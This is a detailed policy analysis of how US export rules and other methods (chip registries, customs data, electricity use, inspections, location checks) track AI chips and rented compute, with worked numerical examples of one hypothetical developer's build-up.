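A data centre may buy chips for unrestricted customers and begin serving a restricted one a year later. If serving that customer takes the data centre above the threshold, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs a licence, even though the chips haven't moved. This rule applies to whoever has the chips, including an operator that had no part in importing them. A supplier that ships chips without a licence must warn the recipient about the rule in writing, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

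A takeover could presumably have the same effect. If a Chinese group buys a Singapore company that rents 1,000 H100s, the customer's ultimate parent changes while the contract stays the same. To detect the change, the data centre's operator would need to find out that its customer's shares had been sold.

Data centres that were already serving restricted companies must obtain a licence, not just apply for one, within 90 days (by 17 February 2027) if they want to continue. BIS threatens "future export restrictions" against those that continue without one, but Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) points out that the rule doesn't explain what happens to a data centre whose application is still pending. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or posts, but Katten notes that the explanation published with it appears to contradict this by giving their operators 90 days before they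 need a licence.

### What the threshold misses

According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the rule leaves unclear whether a data centre must add together the computing power it provides to separate restricted customers. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s, each has access to 6.3 million TPP, but the data centre provides 12.7 million in total. The threshold refers to access for the plural "companies", so adding them is the safer reading. Under that reading, one customer's order could require a licence because of another customer's order, which neither could foresee.

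A more serious problem for tracking accumulated capacity is that the threshold applies to each data centre or linked group, so nobody has to add up what one customer rents from unrelated operators. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten operators, for a total of 7,000 chips or about 111 million TPP, while every operator stayed below 12 million TPP. If the company connected the ten sites to train one model, they might become linked data centres, but the operators might not know. It wouldn't need to connect them if it used the chips only to answer queries.

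Operators must also decide what counts as access. WilmerHale observes that the rule doesn't define "remote access". A customer might reserve 500 H100s, use 900 on its busiest day and be entitled to draw on a pool of 5,000. Only the first figure is below the threshold. TPP measures speed, so under a literal reading, renting 800 H100s exceeds the threshold whether the rental lasts an afternoon or a year.

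The 90-day deadline applies to data centres that provide a "significant volume of compute power", which the rule doesn't define either. WilmerHale thinks BIS appears to mean the 12 million TPP threshold, and that is the natural reading. But an operator providing 8 million TPP would be relying on an inference if it assumed the deadline didn't apply, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer treats the question as open.

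The rule's text doesn't cover data centres inside the United States. Section 744.24 applies only to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, and chips installed in the United States haven't been exported, as the National Law Review explains. This rule wouldn't stop a Chinese company from renting 50,000 H100s in Texas. The January 2024 proposal on foreign cloud customers would have addressed part of that gap.

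### Older rules that also look past the buyer

BIS claims that some of this remote access already needed a licence. A rule that took effect in November 2023 requires a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. BIS stated in guidance on 31 May 2026 that this requirement applies to such companies worldwide, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

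According to Holland & Knight, BIS says in its explanation of the November 2026 rule that the older requirement also covers cases where a restricted company buys the chips, directly or indirectly, or remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. BIS adds that the requirement always covered these cases, and that companies that have broken it should disclose this voluntarily.

The two tests catch different customers. All the examples below use H100s.

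| Data centre's chips | Chips one restricted company rents | Share | Aggregate TPP | Over 50%? | Over 12 million TPP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 60% | 9.5 million | Yes | No |
| 2,000 | 1,100 | 55% | 17.4 million | Yes | Yes |
| 100,000 | 40,000 | 40% | 633 million | No | Yes |
| 2,000 | 700 | 35% | 11.1 million | No | No |

The share of a data centre that a developer rents is a poor measure of what the developer can do. The customer with 40,000 chips passes the older test because its data centre is very large, while the customer with 600 chips fails. The new threshold corrects this for large rentals.

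The government's account of the older rule is hard to reconcile with the advice it gave in 2009 and 2014. Wiley writes that export controls did not bar such remote access before November 2026, and Morrison Foerster calls the government's claims about earlier deployments "contestable". A company that rented chips to a Chinese customer in 2024 could therefore have reasonably believed it was acting legally. Whether BIS has the authority to regulate computing services at all is a separate dispute.

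BIS had already started asking for the names of remote users in January 2026, when it relaxed its licensing policy for some exports to China, including Nvidia's H200. The recipient must have customer checks that prevent unauthorised remote access (Federal Register, 2026), and the applicant must give BIS a list of intended remote users in eight named countries (PRIA, *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*). This is a more direct way to learn who will use the chips, because the government receives the names before it decides on the export. But intended users can change, and the list covers only those countries and only chips for which someone has applied for a licence.

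### Rental and smuggling in Southeast Asia

In November 2025, The Wall Street Journal documented a chain of intermediaries between Nvidia and a Chinese AI company. Aivres, a California server company, sold 32 racks with about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips to Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company, for roughly $100 million. Indosat put them in a Jakarta data centre for a customer it had already found, the Shanghai AI company INF Tech. The Journal also reported that Inspur, a Chinese server maker on a US trade blacklist, owned about a third of Aivres.

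Nvidia would have recorded a sale to Aivres, Aivres a sale to Indosat, and Indosat a rental to INF Tech. A regulator that read only the first two records would have seen an American server maker and an Indonesian phone company, but not INF Tech. At 2.592 million TPP per rack, the 32 racks total 83 million TPP, about seven times the new threshold.

The report described remote use, and nothing suggested that the chips had left Indonesia. The rental looked legal under BIS's published advice at the time. Under the reading BIS announced in November 2026, it would have mattered whether INF Tech was using more than half of the data centre's computing power. If the arrangement continued after the new rule took effect, Indosat would need a licence by 17 February.

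The facts about Megaspeed are less settled. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that this Singapore company, spun off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023, had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia products. The US Commerce Department was investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies get around export controls, and Singapore's police confirmed that they were also investigating. Nvidia said that it had visited Megaspeed's sites and found no reason to think chips had been diverted, and that the company was wholly owned and operated outside China. There is good evidence for the purchases, the company's origins and the investigations, but the claim that Megaspeed sent chips to China is an allegation, and the company's corporate history doesn't prove it.

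Even if every chip was where Nvidia expected, the chips' location wouldn't show who was using them. A site visit can detect smuggling, but an inspector needs the customer list to detect remote use. Megaspeed's origins also make it a good test of BIS's concern about spin-offs. If it has no Chinese parent and its headquarters are really in Singapore, its own use of the chips falls outside the ultimate-parent test, though renting them to a Chinese company could still require a licence.

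Smuggling usually requires a false statement about where the hardware is going or who will receive it. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with deceiving server suppliers about the equipment's final user. The servers, worth about $390 million, went from Singapore to Malaysia, and ministers said they might contain Nvidia chips. If such a charge is true, the sellers' records list the wrong end user, and any flag based on those records will have the same error. In a legal rental like the one in Jakarta, every record can be correct, but the regulator still needs the last contract to identify the user.

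### Deciding who owns the customer

Applying a look-through rule requires knowing who owns each customer and how large a stake counts. Suppose a company headquartered in Singapore rents 2,000 H100s. A Beijing company owns 40% of it, two founders who live in Shenzhen together own 25%, and a Singapore fund owns the other 35%.

If an "ultimate parent" must own more than half of a company, a company headquartered in Singapore has no parent when a Beijing company owns 40% of it and other people and companies in China own 25%. It isn't restricted under that reading, because its own headquarters are in Singapore, though the customer checks should reveal the combined 65% stake. The Beijing company may still control it if it can appoint most of the directors. Holland & Knight thinks BIS's instructions for the checks adopt a broader reading of "ultimate parent" that includes control.

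The law firms describe the test differently. Katten bases it on where the customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered. Jones Day includes any company that individuals or entities in a restricted country own or control, which appears to cover the Singapore company. A data centre's lawyers could therefore approve or reject this customer depending on which summary they read.

Another US rule uses a fixed percentage. In September 2025, BIS extended the restrictions on certain blacklisted companies to any company in which they own at least 50%, separately or together. In November it suspended the rule for a year (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). PRIA's *Closed-Door Talks on Exporting Cutting-Edge Tech* lists the suspension as extended to 10 January 2027. A percentage is easier to apply than a test of control, but owners can avoid the rule by keeping their combined stake below 50%.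 Inspur's reported one-third stake in Aivres would be below that threshold.

Companies can also move their headquarters, as Manus, an AI start-up founded in China, did when it relocated to Singapore in 2025. A company may have ordinary commercial reasons for moving, so treating every relocated company as Chinese would be unfair. But if the regulator accepts a new address without checking where the managers and owners are, a company can easily avoid being treated as Chinese by relocating.

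Much of the data on company ownership isn't public. The US Treasury stopped requiring companies formed in the United States to report their beneficial owners in March 2025. The EU's highest court struck down general public access to ownership registers in 2022. Singapore keeps a central register of who controls its companies, but only public agencies can consult it. A Malaysian data centre checking a Singapore customer would therefore depend largely on documents from the customer.

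The Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that financial regulators use worldwide, would prevent a misspelt name from looking like a new company. Its public database can also show which parent includes a company in its consolidated accounts. But the Singapore company in the example might have no such parent, so the database wouldn't reveal its Chinese shareholders. A regulator would have to ask separately about large minority owners, rights to appoint directors and contracts that give control.

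### What a look-through rule adds to each method

Suppose a leasing company owns 5,000 H100s and rents them to a specialist cloud, which rents them to a larger cloud, which rents them to a developer. If each of the three suppliers files a flag naming its direct customer, the regulator receives three flags for the same 5,000 chips, and only one names the developer. If a look-through rule makes all three suppliers name the developer, the flags add up to 15,000 chips for the developer, three times the actual number.

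One solution is for the leasing company to report which chips it owns and where they are, and for the larger cloud, which deals with the developer, to report who uses them. A shared reference number would connect the two notices. Every supplier in the chain would have to pass that number on, including resellers that own no chips. If one of them were in a country where the rule couldn't be enforced, the regulator might know only that the chips had gone to a foreign reseller.

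Under the remote-access rule, sellers and data centres have to collect information about ultimate users, and Katten advises data centres to track the computing power of each customer group across linked sites. Those records would be very useful for calculating a developer's total compute, but they stay with the companies unless BIS asks for them or somebody applies for a licence. The exception is the monthly reports on hardware shipments to five countries.

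A look-through rule for position reports would make the ultimate parent file one report for its whole group. This would prevent a developer from dividing 60,000 chips among six subsidiaries that each fall below a reporting threshold of 10,001. It would also avoid counting chips twice when one subsidiary rents them to another. But the developer would still supply the list of subsidiaries, and could leave one out by mistake or on purpose.

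If a developer leaves an affiliate out of its report, suppliers' reports could expose the omission, but only if the suppliers learned who owns the affiliate from someone other than the developer. Suppose a developer uses 120,000 rented H100s, 20,000 of them rented by an affiliate it doesn't disclose, and gives its cloud providers the same list of affiliates it gives the regulator. The developer reports 100,000 chips, the providers' notices also add up to 100,000 under its name, and the regulator finds no discrepancy.

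## Checking reports against chip registries, imports and electricity use

Comparing a developer's report with its suppliers' notices exposes false statements only if neither party relies on the other for information. Chip makers' sales ledgers, customs declarations and electricity meters are useful because they provide independent information, though none of them measures how much compute a developer can use.

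### How reconciliation works

In reconciliation, the regulator compares the balance in a developer's position report with the balance expected from transaction records, and investigates any difference. Suppose a developer reports holding 50,000 H100s on 31 March. Over the next three months, its suppliers file notices for 12,000 more, and the developer reports selling 2,000. The regulator expects it to hold 60,000 on 30 June, but the developer reports 56,500, leaving a difference of 3,500 to investigate.

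When officials ask about the other 3,500, the developer produces delivery notes showing that 2,400 left the seller in June and arrived on 2 July. Another 700 had failed, and the developer had sent them back to the manufacturer without telling the regulator. The developer may have miscounted the remaining 400, lent them to an affiliate or left them out on purpose. Officials will need to visit or look more closely at its records to find out which, but they now have to look for 400 chips rather than check 60,000.

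| Reported holdings | Possible error or delay | Possible concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Lower than predicted | Chips are in transit, or nobody subtracted failed ones | The developer left chips out or passed them on without a notice |
| Higher than predicted | A seller filed late or under a subsidiary's name | A seller hid a sale that the developer reported |

Matching figures don't prove that everyone is honest, since a purchase that neither party reports is missing from both sets of figures. Officials should also compare each type of chip separately, because in a total measured in H100-equivalents, 100 missing B200s would cancel out 227 unexpected H100s.

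### Nuclear material accounting

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has used this method for decades to check that countries aren't diverting uranium or plutonium to weapons. IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) divides a country's nuclear sites into "material balance areas", most of which are a single plant. The country files two main kinds of record for each area:

- An inventory change report lists what entered, left or changed form. It is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the change happened.
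- A physical inventory listing gives everything present on the date of a count, and is due within 30 days of that date.

The agency then compares them:

unaccounted material = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing physical stock

For the developer with the missing chips, the difference is (50,000 + 12,000 − 2,000) − 56,500 = 3,500. A negative result would mean that more chips were counted than the records account for.

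A country's first opening stock comes from an initial report, due within 30 days of the end of the month in which its agreement takes effect. When nuclear material moves between plants, the receiving plant first records the shipper's figure and reports a separate correction if its own measurement differs. A chip regulator could copy this by automatically adding the seller's figure to the buyer's total and requiring the buyer to report any short delivery. Within the United States, the NRC, which regulates civilian nuclear plants, also requires both transaction reports and physical inventory listings, which go into one national database.

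Chips are easier to count than most nuclear material. A plant that processes plutonium as powder or liquid has to weigh and sample it, and some sticks to the pipes. If the plant handles 8,000 kg a year and its measurements are off by 1%, 80 kg could be missing without anyone being sure. The IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly enough for one bomb. For countable items such as sealed fuel rods, the IAEA normally expects no difference between the records and the count. The US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for* adds that any difference points to a problem, such as an accounting mistake, that someone should investigate.

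Chips are countable items too, but a large developer's records will rarely match its physical count exactly. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) estimates that about 5% of Nvidia's A100 chips fail each year in heavily used data centres. The paper derives this rough figure from a manufacturer's specification and experience with an older supercomputer. At that rate, a developer with 100,000 chips would replace 5,000 a year. If it recorded the replacements but forgot to remove the failed chips, its records would show 5,000 too many after a year.

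Other differences make chips harder to track. Plutonium emits radiation that instruments can detect, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that AI chips are hard to distinguish from other computers at a distance. Nuclear material also has to cross a physical boundary to leave a material balance area, whereas a developer's computing capacity can change without any chips moving when a rental begins or ends.

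### Chip registries

A chip registry is a database of advanced chips and their current owners, which the parties update when a chip changes hands. The regulator could use it to track the additions and removals in the equation. Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed in a 2023 paper that BIS keep a registry of exported AI chips. Sastry and colleagues' *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes an international version, which auditors could use to find out who had diverted a chip.

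Taken together, these and later proposals would record the following:

| Event | Who reports it | What the registry records |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Chip producer | A unique identifier and the type of chip |
| Sale or resale | Seller or reseller | The new owner and the date |
| Installation or move | Data-centre operator or owner | The location |
| Scrapping or loss | Owner | That the chip is no longer in use |

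The proposals differ on how much information to collect and who should collect it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would have the United States and its allies track chips from fabrication to destruction. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would put the records in one central database, add each chip's declared use, and have certified outside auditors check large facilities. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) makes the most modest proposal. Companies would have a month to notify BIS when more than 100 controlled chips changed owner or location in a transaction involving a foreign party or place. CNAS thinks BIS could do this with its existing budget and powers.

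BIS could therefore start soonest with a registry of exported chips, but this would leave out the chips that American developers use at home. An international registry would cover both if the countries where chips are made and installed agreed to take part.

Each chip also needs an identifier that is hard to copy onto another chip. Sastry and colleagues say that how to add one cheaply without damaging the chip is an open question, and suggest using small physical variations between chips as a fingerprint. They are less worried about unregistered factories, because secretly building one that could make competitive AI chips would be extremely difficult. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) counts fewer than two dozen facilities that could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023, and considers a registry feasible in the near term.

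Millions of chips were already in use before anyone proposed these systems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that countries declare which data centres hold AI chips, identify and count the chips, and let inspectors check a random sample. Governments could look for undeclared chips through intelligence work and whistleblowers. They could also compare registrations with chip makers' old sales records. If a maker had sold 500,000 chips of one type and owners had registered only 420,000, officials would know to look for the other 80,000, though owners would have scrapped some of them.

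A regulator could also begin with new chips and wait until they make up a large share of the total, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates would take more than a year. But a regulator that ignored older chips would have the wrong starting figure for every established developer's compute.

A chip registry lists who owns chips but doesn't by itself show who rents them. When Anthropic rented Colossus 1, the owner stayed the same, so a registry would have recorded no transfer. Sastry and colleagues make the same point about ownership data in general and propose combining such data with reports from cloud providers.

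The combination also lets a regulator check the providers. Suppose a provider is the registered owner of 100,000 chips and leases none from others. It reports that it rents out 70,000, uses 20,000 itself and has 4,000 idle. It then has to account for the remaining 6,000, even if no customer has admitted to using them. This check works even if a developer has hidden an affiliate, although the provider could still attribute the chips to the wrong customer.

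### Opioid shipments and pooled sales records

The United States has long pooled sellers' records for opioid painkillers, which are legal but often diverted to illegal use. Manufacturers and distributors must report their sales to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which keeps the reports in a database called ARCOS. A distributor knew how many pills it had sold to a pharmacy but not how many its competitors had sold there, while ARCOS included sales from all of them.

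Congressional investigators found that distributors had sent 20.8 million opioid pills to two pharmacies in Williamson, West Virginia, between 2006 and 2016. That was more than 7,000 pills for each of the town's roughly 2,900 residents. The DEA had the figures while the shipments were still going on.

In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general concluded that the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) had been slow to respond to the opioid crisis and had not made full use of its data. Distributors also had to report suspicious orders, but the DEA's central database of these reports covered only eight of about 1,400 manufacturers and distributors. The Government Accountability Office found in 2020 that the DEA still did little to search its data for suspicious patterns before it had a suspect.

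If a chip regulator pools sellers' records, someone has to be responsible for acting on the totals.

In 2018 the DEA began using its data to show distributors how many other suppliers had recently sold a drug to the same customer, and Congress then required it to show the quantities as well. Distributors don't see which competitor sold what. A chip regulator could do the same, so that a seller could see that a buyer of 985 chips had already bought 30,000 elsewhere. Rival companies wouldn't have to exchange customer lists.

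ARCOS has the same blind spot as a chip registry. It shows which pharmacy bought the pills, but not which patients received them.

### Customs records and Malaysia's plan

Customs records can show additions to a developer's compute, and removals from it, that the developer or its suppliers failed to report. The records also cover data centres in the United States, because many AI servers for American developers come from factories in Taiwan or Mexico. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, analysing trade data is possible now, while a registry would take longer.

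Officials can compare one country's export records with another's import records. If exporters declare 2,000 servers bound for Malaysia and importers there declare 1,500, the other 500 may still be in transit, or somebody may have diverted them.

Import records are crude, however. The tariff codes that countries share put AI servers in the same categories as ordinary computers, so an official may have to estimate the number of chips from the price. The importer may be a server maker or a logistics company rather than the developer. Smugglers also lie on the forms, and CNAS's 2025 paper cites press reports of sellers who labelled chips as tea or toys. Existing records give so little information that the paper's estimate of the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 ranges from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000.

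On 12 November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said a new law would require data centres to disclose how many GPUs they import and how much electricity they use, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). He said some companies had rented data centre space, imported GPUs and later re-exported them. But six days later he said Malaysia had received no evidence that tenants had broken US rules by doing so, and that he wanted to see their shipping manifests before accusing anyone, as CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* reports.

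Malaysia may be able to calculate part of the balance itself. Since July 2025 it has had extra requirements for exporting American AI chips or moving them through the country, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). For example, if importers declared 100,000 controlled chips and exporters declared 5,000, data centres and warehouses should hold 95,000. If the data centres and warehouses reported only 80,000, officials would have a reason to visit them.

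*Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the Digital Ministry expects to introduce the bill in 2027, subject to government approval. In late November, the trade ministry still had no details of data centres' customers in China.

The disclosures will cover only GPUs subject to US export controls, but a data centre's meter measures the power used by all its equipment, so the electricity figures will be harder to use. An operator could send 5,000 controlled chips abroad and replace them with uncontrolled ones, and its electricity use might hardly change.

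### Estimating chips from electricity

Epoch AI put xAI's Colossus site at 200,000 chips and about 300 megawatts in March 2025. That is about 1.5 kilowatts per chip. An Nvidia H100 is rated at 0.7 kilowatts, so more than half of the power was for other server components, the network and cooling.

A regulator could use that ratio to estimate the number of chips at another site. If the site draws 30 megawatts, it would have about 20,000 chips. But that assumes it resembles Colossus, and the answer changes a good deal if it doesn't:

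| Assumption about the 30-megawatt site | Chips running |
|---|---|
| It uses 1.5 kilowatts per chip, like Colossus | 20,000 |
| It has B200s, rated at 1 kilowatt, and the other power use rises in proportion | 14,000 |
| It has H100s, but draws only 70% of its full power on average | 28,600 |
| It has H100s, but a fifth of the power goes to unrelated equipment | 16,000 |

If the site has B200s and also uses a fifth of its power for something else, the estimate falls to 11,200 chips. The highest estimate is more than two and a half times the lowest. The type of chip also affects estimates of computing power, because the 14,000 B200s have about as much as 31,800 H100s. An official who wrongly assumed that the site had H100s would overestimate the number of chips and underestimate their total computing power.

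Cooling also causes errors because it takes far more power at some sites than at others. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* adds that chips may arrive long before anyone installs them, and concludes that reliable checks would require physical audits or some way to track individual chips. A utility's bill can also understate a site's electricity use if the site generates some of its own, as Colossus has done with gas turbines. Analysts sometimes calculate a site's power from its number of chips. The regulator can't use such an estimate to check that number, so it needs meter readings.

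Electricity use is better for finding large contradictions than small ones. If an operator claims to be running 20,000 H100s but its site draws 5 megawatts, that leaves 250 watts per chip, about a third of the H100's rated power, even before counting cooling and the rest of the server. Most of the chips must be idle, in storage or somewhere else. Removing only 2,000 of them would reduce power use by about 3 megawatts from 30, but a month of lighter use could equally explain that drop.

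### Satellite images and inspections

Satellite images can help find a large data centre that a developer left off its list of sites. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, 50,000 chips need 75 megawatts, and the electrical and cooling equipment for that much power may be visible from above. Epoch AI has used images of cooling equipment to estimate how much power data centres can use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that searching for secret data centres may work for sites with more than 50,000 chips, but is less reliable than tracking the chips themselves.

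An image doesn't show who owns or rents the computers, or whether they are AI computers. Sastry and colleagues note that most large data centres contain general-purpose hardware. They add that a determined developer could build underground, though at much greater cost.

Inspectors can count chips directly, and they don't need to count them all. The CNAS paper from 2023 proposes choosing chips at random from the registry and asking their owners to produce them at short notice. It gives a formula for the number of checks:

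checks = ln(1 − confidence) ÷ ln(1 − share missing)

If 1% of the chips are missing, each random check has a 99% chance of finding its chip. The chance that 229 checks all find their chips is about 10%, so that many checks have about a 90% chance of revealing at least one missing chip. CNAS applied this calculation to finding 10,000 smuggled chips among a million exports. To have the same chance within any six-month period, BIS would need about 460 checks a year.

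If a developer reports 100,000 chips but 10,000 are missing, checking 22 chips would probably reveal the shortfall. Detecting a shortfall of 100 would take about 2,300 checks. These estimates apply if the inspector picks the chips and the developer can't borrow replacements in time.

To find chips that the developer left off its list, an inspector has to pick machines in the data centre and look up their serial numbers in the registry.

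Inspectors also have to make sure the chips are real. In March 2026 US authorities arrested a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two colleagues, accusing them of conspiring to divert servers with Nvidia chips to China. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes allegations that the three faked documents and used dummy equipment to pass audits. If so, an inspector who only counted servers would have found the expected number. An inspector can guard against this by checking the chips' identifiers and running a short calculation on the chips.

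### Location checks built into chips

Timing a chip's replies could also show roughly where it is. The 2025 CNAS paper recommends that trusted servers in known places send a message to a chip and time the reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip to a chip 100 kilometres away takes about 1 millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives a reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. An owner can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so the test can show that a chip is close to a server but not that it is far away.

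CNAS says chip designers could add location checks to existing chips through a software update. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install. Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in the House and Senate in May 2025. It would require location checks on restricted AI chips within six months. Exporters would then have to tell BIS if the checks no longer confirmed that a chip was outside the countries of concern.

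To show that a reply came from the right chip, each chip would sign its reply with a secret digital key. Anyone who extracted the key could use a computer in Malaysia to reply in place of a chip in Shenzhen. H100s already contain such keys, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expresses doubt that they would withstand an attack by a capable government. The paper estimated in 2025 that more secure chips would take at least two years. The existing keys might still stop an ordinary smuggler.

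A chip that doesn't reply may be in China, or it may be broken, offline or still in a crate. An operator would have to explain why 5,000 chips didn't reply, and an inspector could check the explanation. Replies can confirm that the chips in a registry are where their owners say they are, but they can't show which developer is using them.

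## One developer's build-up under each method

Suppose a regulator wants to know when a developer passes 50,000 H100-equivalents. The developer and its suppliers are hypothetical. The developer starts the year with no chips and makes seven deals, each on the first day of a month. All the chips are H100s, and none fail.

| Month | Event | Customer in the chip owner's records | Developer's true total |
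|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (January) | Buys 8,000 from seller A | Developer | 8,000 |
| 3 (March) | Rents 9,000 from cloud provider B | Developer | 17,000 |
| 5 (May) | Rents 9,000 from cloud provider C | Developer | 26,000 |
| 7 (July) | An affiliate leases 8,000 from a leasing company | Affiliate | 34,000 |
| 8 (August) | A reseller supplies 9,000 of B's chips | Reseller | 43,000 |
| 10 (October) | The contract with C grows by 9,000 | Developer | 52,000 |
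| 11 (November) | Buys 12,000 from seller A | Developer | 64,000 |

The developer passes 50,000 chips on 1 October by extending an existing contract. By the end of the year it owns 20,000 chips, rents 27,000 in its own name, and uses another 17,000 through the affiliate and the reseller. Every company files what the rules require, and at first the reseller doesn't have to file anything.

### What the notices add up to

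If sellers and cloud providers must report any single deal of 10,000 chips or more within 30 days, the regulator receives one notice all year, for the November purchase of 12,000 chips. This can happen even if the developer isn't splitting its orders to stay under the threshold, since 8,000 or 9,000 chips is a normal amount to order at once.

The regulator sees more if each supplier has to add up its deals with the same customer over twelve months and report once the total reaches 10,000 chips. C then reports 18,000 chips in October and A reports 20,000 in November, for a total of 38,000. B also supplies 18,000 of the developer's chips, but half of them are under the reseller's name, so B counts only 9,000 for each customer and doesn't file.

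The twelve months have to be a rolling period. The AI Diffusion Rule's allowance for each recipient ran by calendar year, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). If the same eleven months had begun in July, a calendar-year count would have split A's two sales across two years, and C's two contracts as well, reducing the visible total from 38,000 to 12,000.

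Suppose suppliers must report every deal above 5,000 chips, and the regulator can link every customer's name to the developer. The regulator then sees all seven deals. The notice about C's extension is due by 31 October, so the regulator learns of the crossing within 30 days. If it couldn't link the names, it would see only 47,000 chips under the developer's name at the end of the year and would conclude that the developer was still below the line.

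The regulator can link the names only if it asks for the right ones. Mondaq notes that the Diffusion Rule allowed for data centres where different companies own the building, own the chips, guard the site, protect the computer systems and use the computing power. If the form had a single box for "customer", B could truthfully enter the reseller.

Linking can also cause a false alarm. If B and the reseller both file a notice in August naming the developer as the user of the same 9,000 chips, the regulator counts them twice and reaches a total of 52,000 when the developer has 43,000. The regulator would think the developer had passed the threshold two months before it did.

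Egan and Heim's proposal differs by measuring use, with each provider tallying a customer's chip-hours. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations and all chips run constantly at 40% utilisation. C's tally for the developer reaches the threshold around 25 December, and B's tally for the direct rental reaches it around 19 January. But the developer's chips have together performed 10^26 operations by about 24 June, when it has only 26,000 of them. No provider could see that, because the developer's own chips did almost half the work and chips rented from B and C did the rest.

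### What quarterly reports contain

Suppose instead that the developer reports its holdings on the last day of each quarter and has 30 days to file. It truthfully reports 43,000 for 30 September, but if it files on 30 October, that figure is already four weeks out of date. The report for 31 December, which gives 64,000, is due on 30 January, 121 days after the crossing.

That assumes the form asks for everything the developer can use. If it covers only owned chips, the December figure is 20,000, or 47,000 if it also covers directly rented chips. The developer can fill in either form honestly without the regulator learning that it has passed 50,000.

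The quarterly reports that BIS proposed in the Federal Register in 2024 would not have helped track this total, because their hardware test applied to single clusters. Even if the developer had connected all 64,000 chips in one cluster, that cluster would have been well below the threshold of about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. The developer would have had to report only if it had conducted or planned a training run above 10^26 operations.

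The proposal's six-month planning window would be useful in a rule about total capacity, though. If the developer had decided by the 15 April deadline to reach 52,000 chips on 1 October, the regulator would have known 169 days in advance. If the developer had decided in August, the July notification would have come too early to include the plan, and the October notification would have been due two weeks after the crossing.

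The monthly US reports that began in November 2026 would also show only part of the build-up. If all the chips went to Malaysia and every company involved were American, A's two sales would appear under the developer's name, for a total of 20,000 chips. Chips shipped to B, C and the leasing company would appear under those companies' names. The form asks for "any additional end users", according to the National Law Review, but a cloud provider often doesn't know its future customers when the chips arrive.

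### When B's rental ends

If everything else stays the same but the developer's direct rental from B ends on 30 September, after month 9, the developer loses 9,000 chips just before C's extension adds 9,000. Its true total in October is then 43,000, and it doesn't pass 50,000 until the November purchase takes it to 55,000.

A ledger that records only the start of each deal still reaches 52,000 in October, so the regulator may write to the developer when it is 7,000 chips below the line. By the time the developer replies, it may have made the November purchase and actually be above the line. If it cancelled that purchase instead, the regulator's total would stay too high indefinitely.

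The developer's quarterly report wouldn't correct this mistake in time, because the developer still had B's chips on 30 September and would rightly include them. The regulator needs either an end date on B's original notice or a second notice when the rental ends.

Two errors can also cancel out. Suppose the regulator misses both the end of B's rental and the reseller's 9,000 chips. Its October total of 43,000 is then correct, even though it includes 9,000 chips the developer no longer has and omits the 9,000 from the reseller. Comparing the figures supplier by supplier, rather than just the totals, would reveal both mistakes.

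The table compares the methods. The middle columns describe the original case, in which B's rental continues, and the last column describes the case in which the rental ends.

| Method | Total visible after all filings for the year | When the regulator learns of the crossing | False alarm if B's rental ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices of single deals of 10,000 or more | 12,000 | Never | None |
| Notices when one supplier's deals reach 10,000 in twelve months | 38,000 | Never | None |
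| Notices of all deals above 5,000, with names linked | 64,000 | By 31 October (30 days) | Yes, in October, unless suppliers report endings |
| Quarterly report of owned chips | 20,000 | Never | None |
| Quarterly report of owned and directly rented chips | 47,000 | Never | None |
| Quarterly report of all usable chips | 64,000 | By 30 January (121 days) | None |

Five of the methods raise no false alarms, but four of those never raise any alarm. The fifth, the full quarterly report, does raise one, but it is accurate only if the developer counts the affiliate and the reseller.

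### Finding the affiliate and the reseller

Return to the original case, in which B's rental continues. Suppose the developer reports only the chips it owns or rents in its own name. Suppliers file a notice of every deal above 5,000, naming their direct customer and, as far as their own checks can establish, its ultimate parent. By 30 October the regulator can compare the developer's report for 30 September with the notices:

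| Source of the chips | Developer's report | Suppliers' notices | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller A | 8,000 | 8,000 | 0 |
| Provider B, rented directly | 9,000 | 9,000 | 0 |
| Provider C | 9,000 | 9,000 | 0 |
| Leasing company, to the affiliate | 0 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
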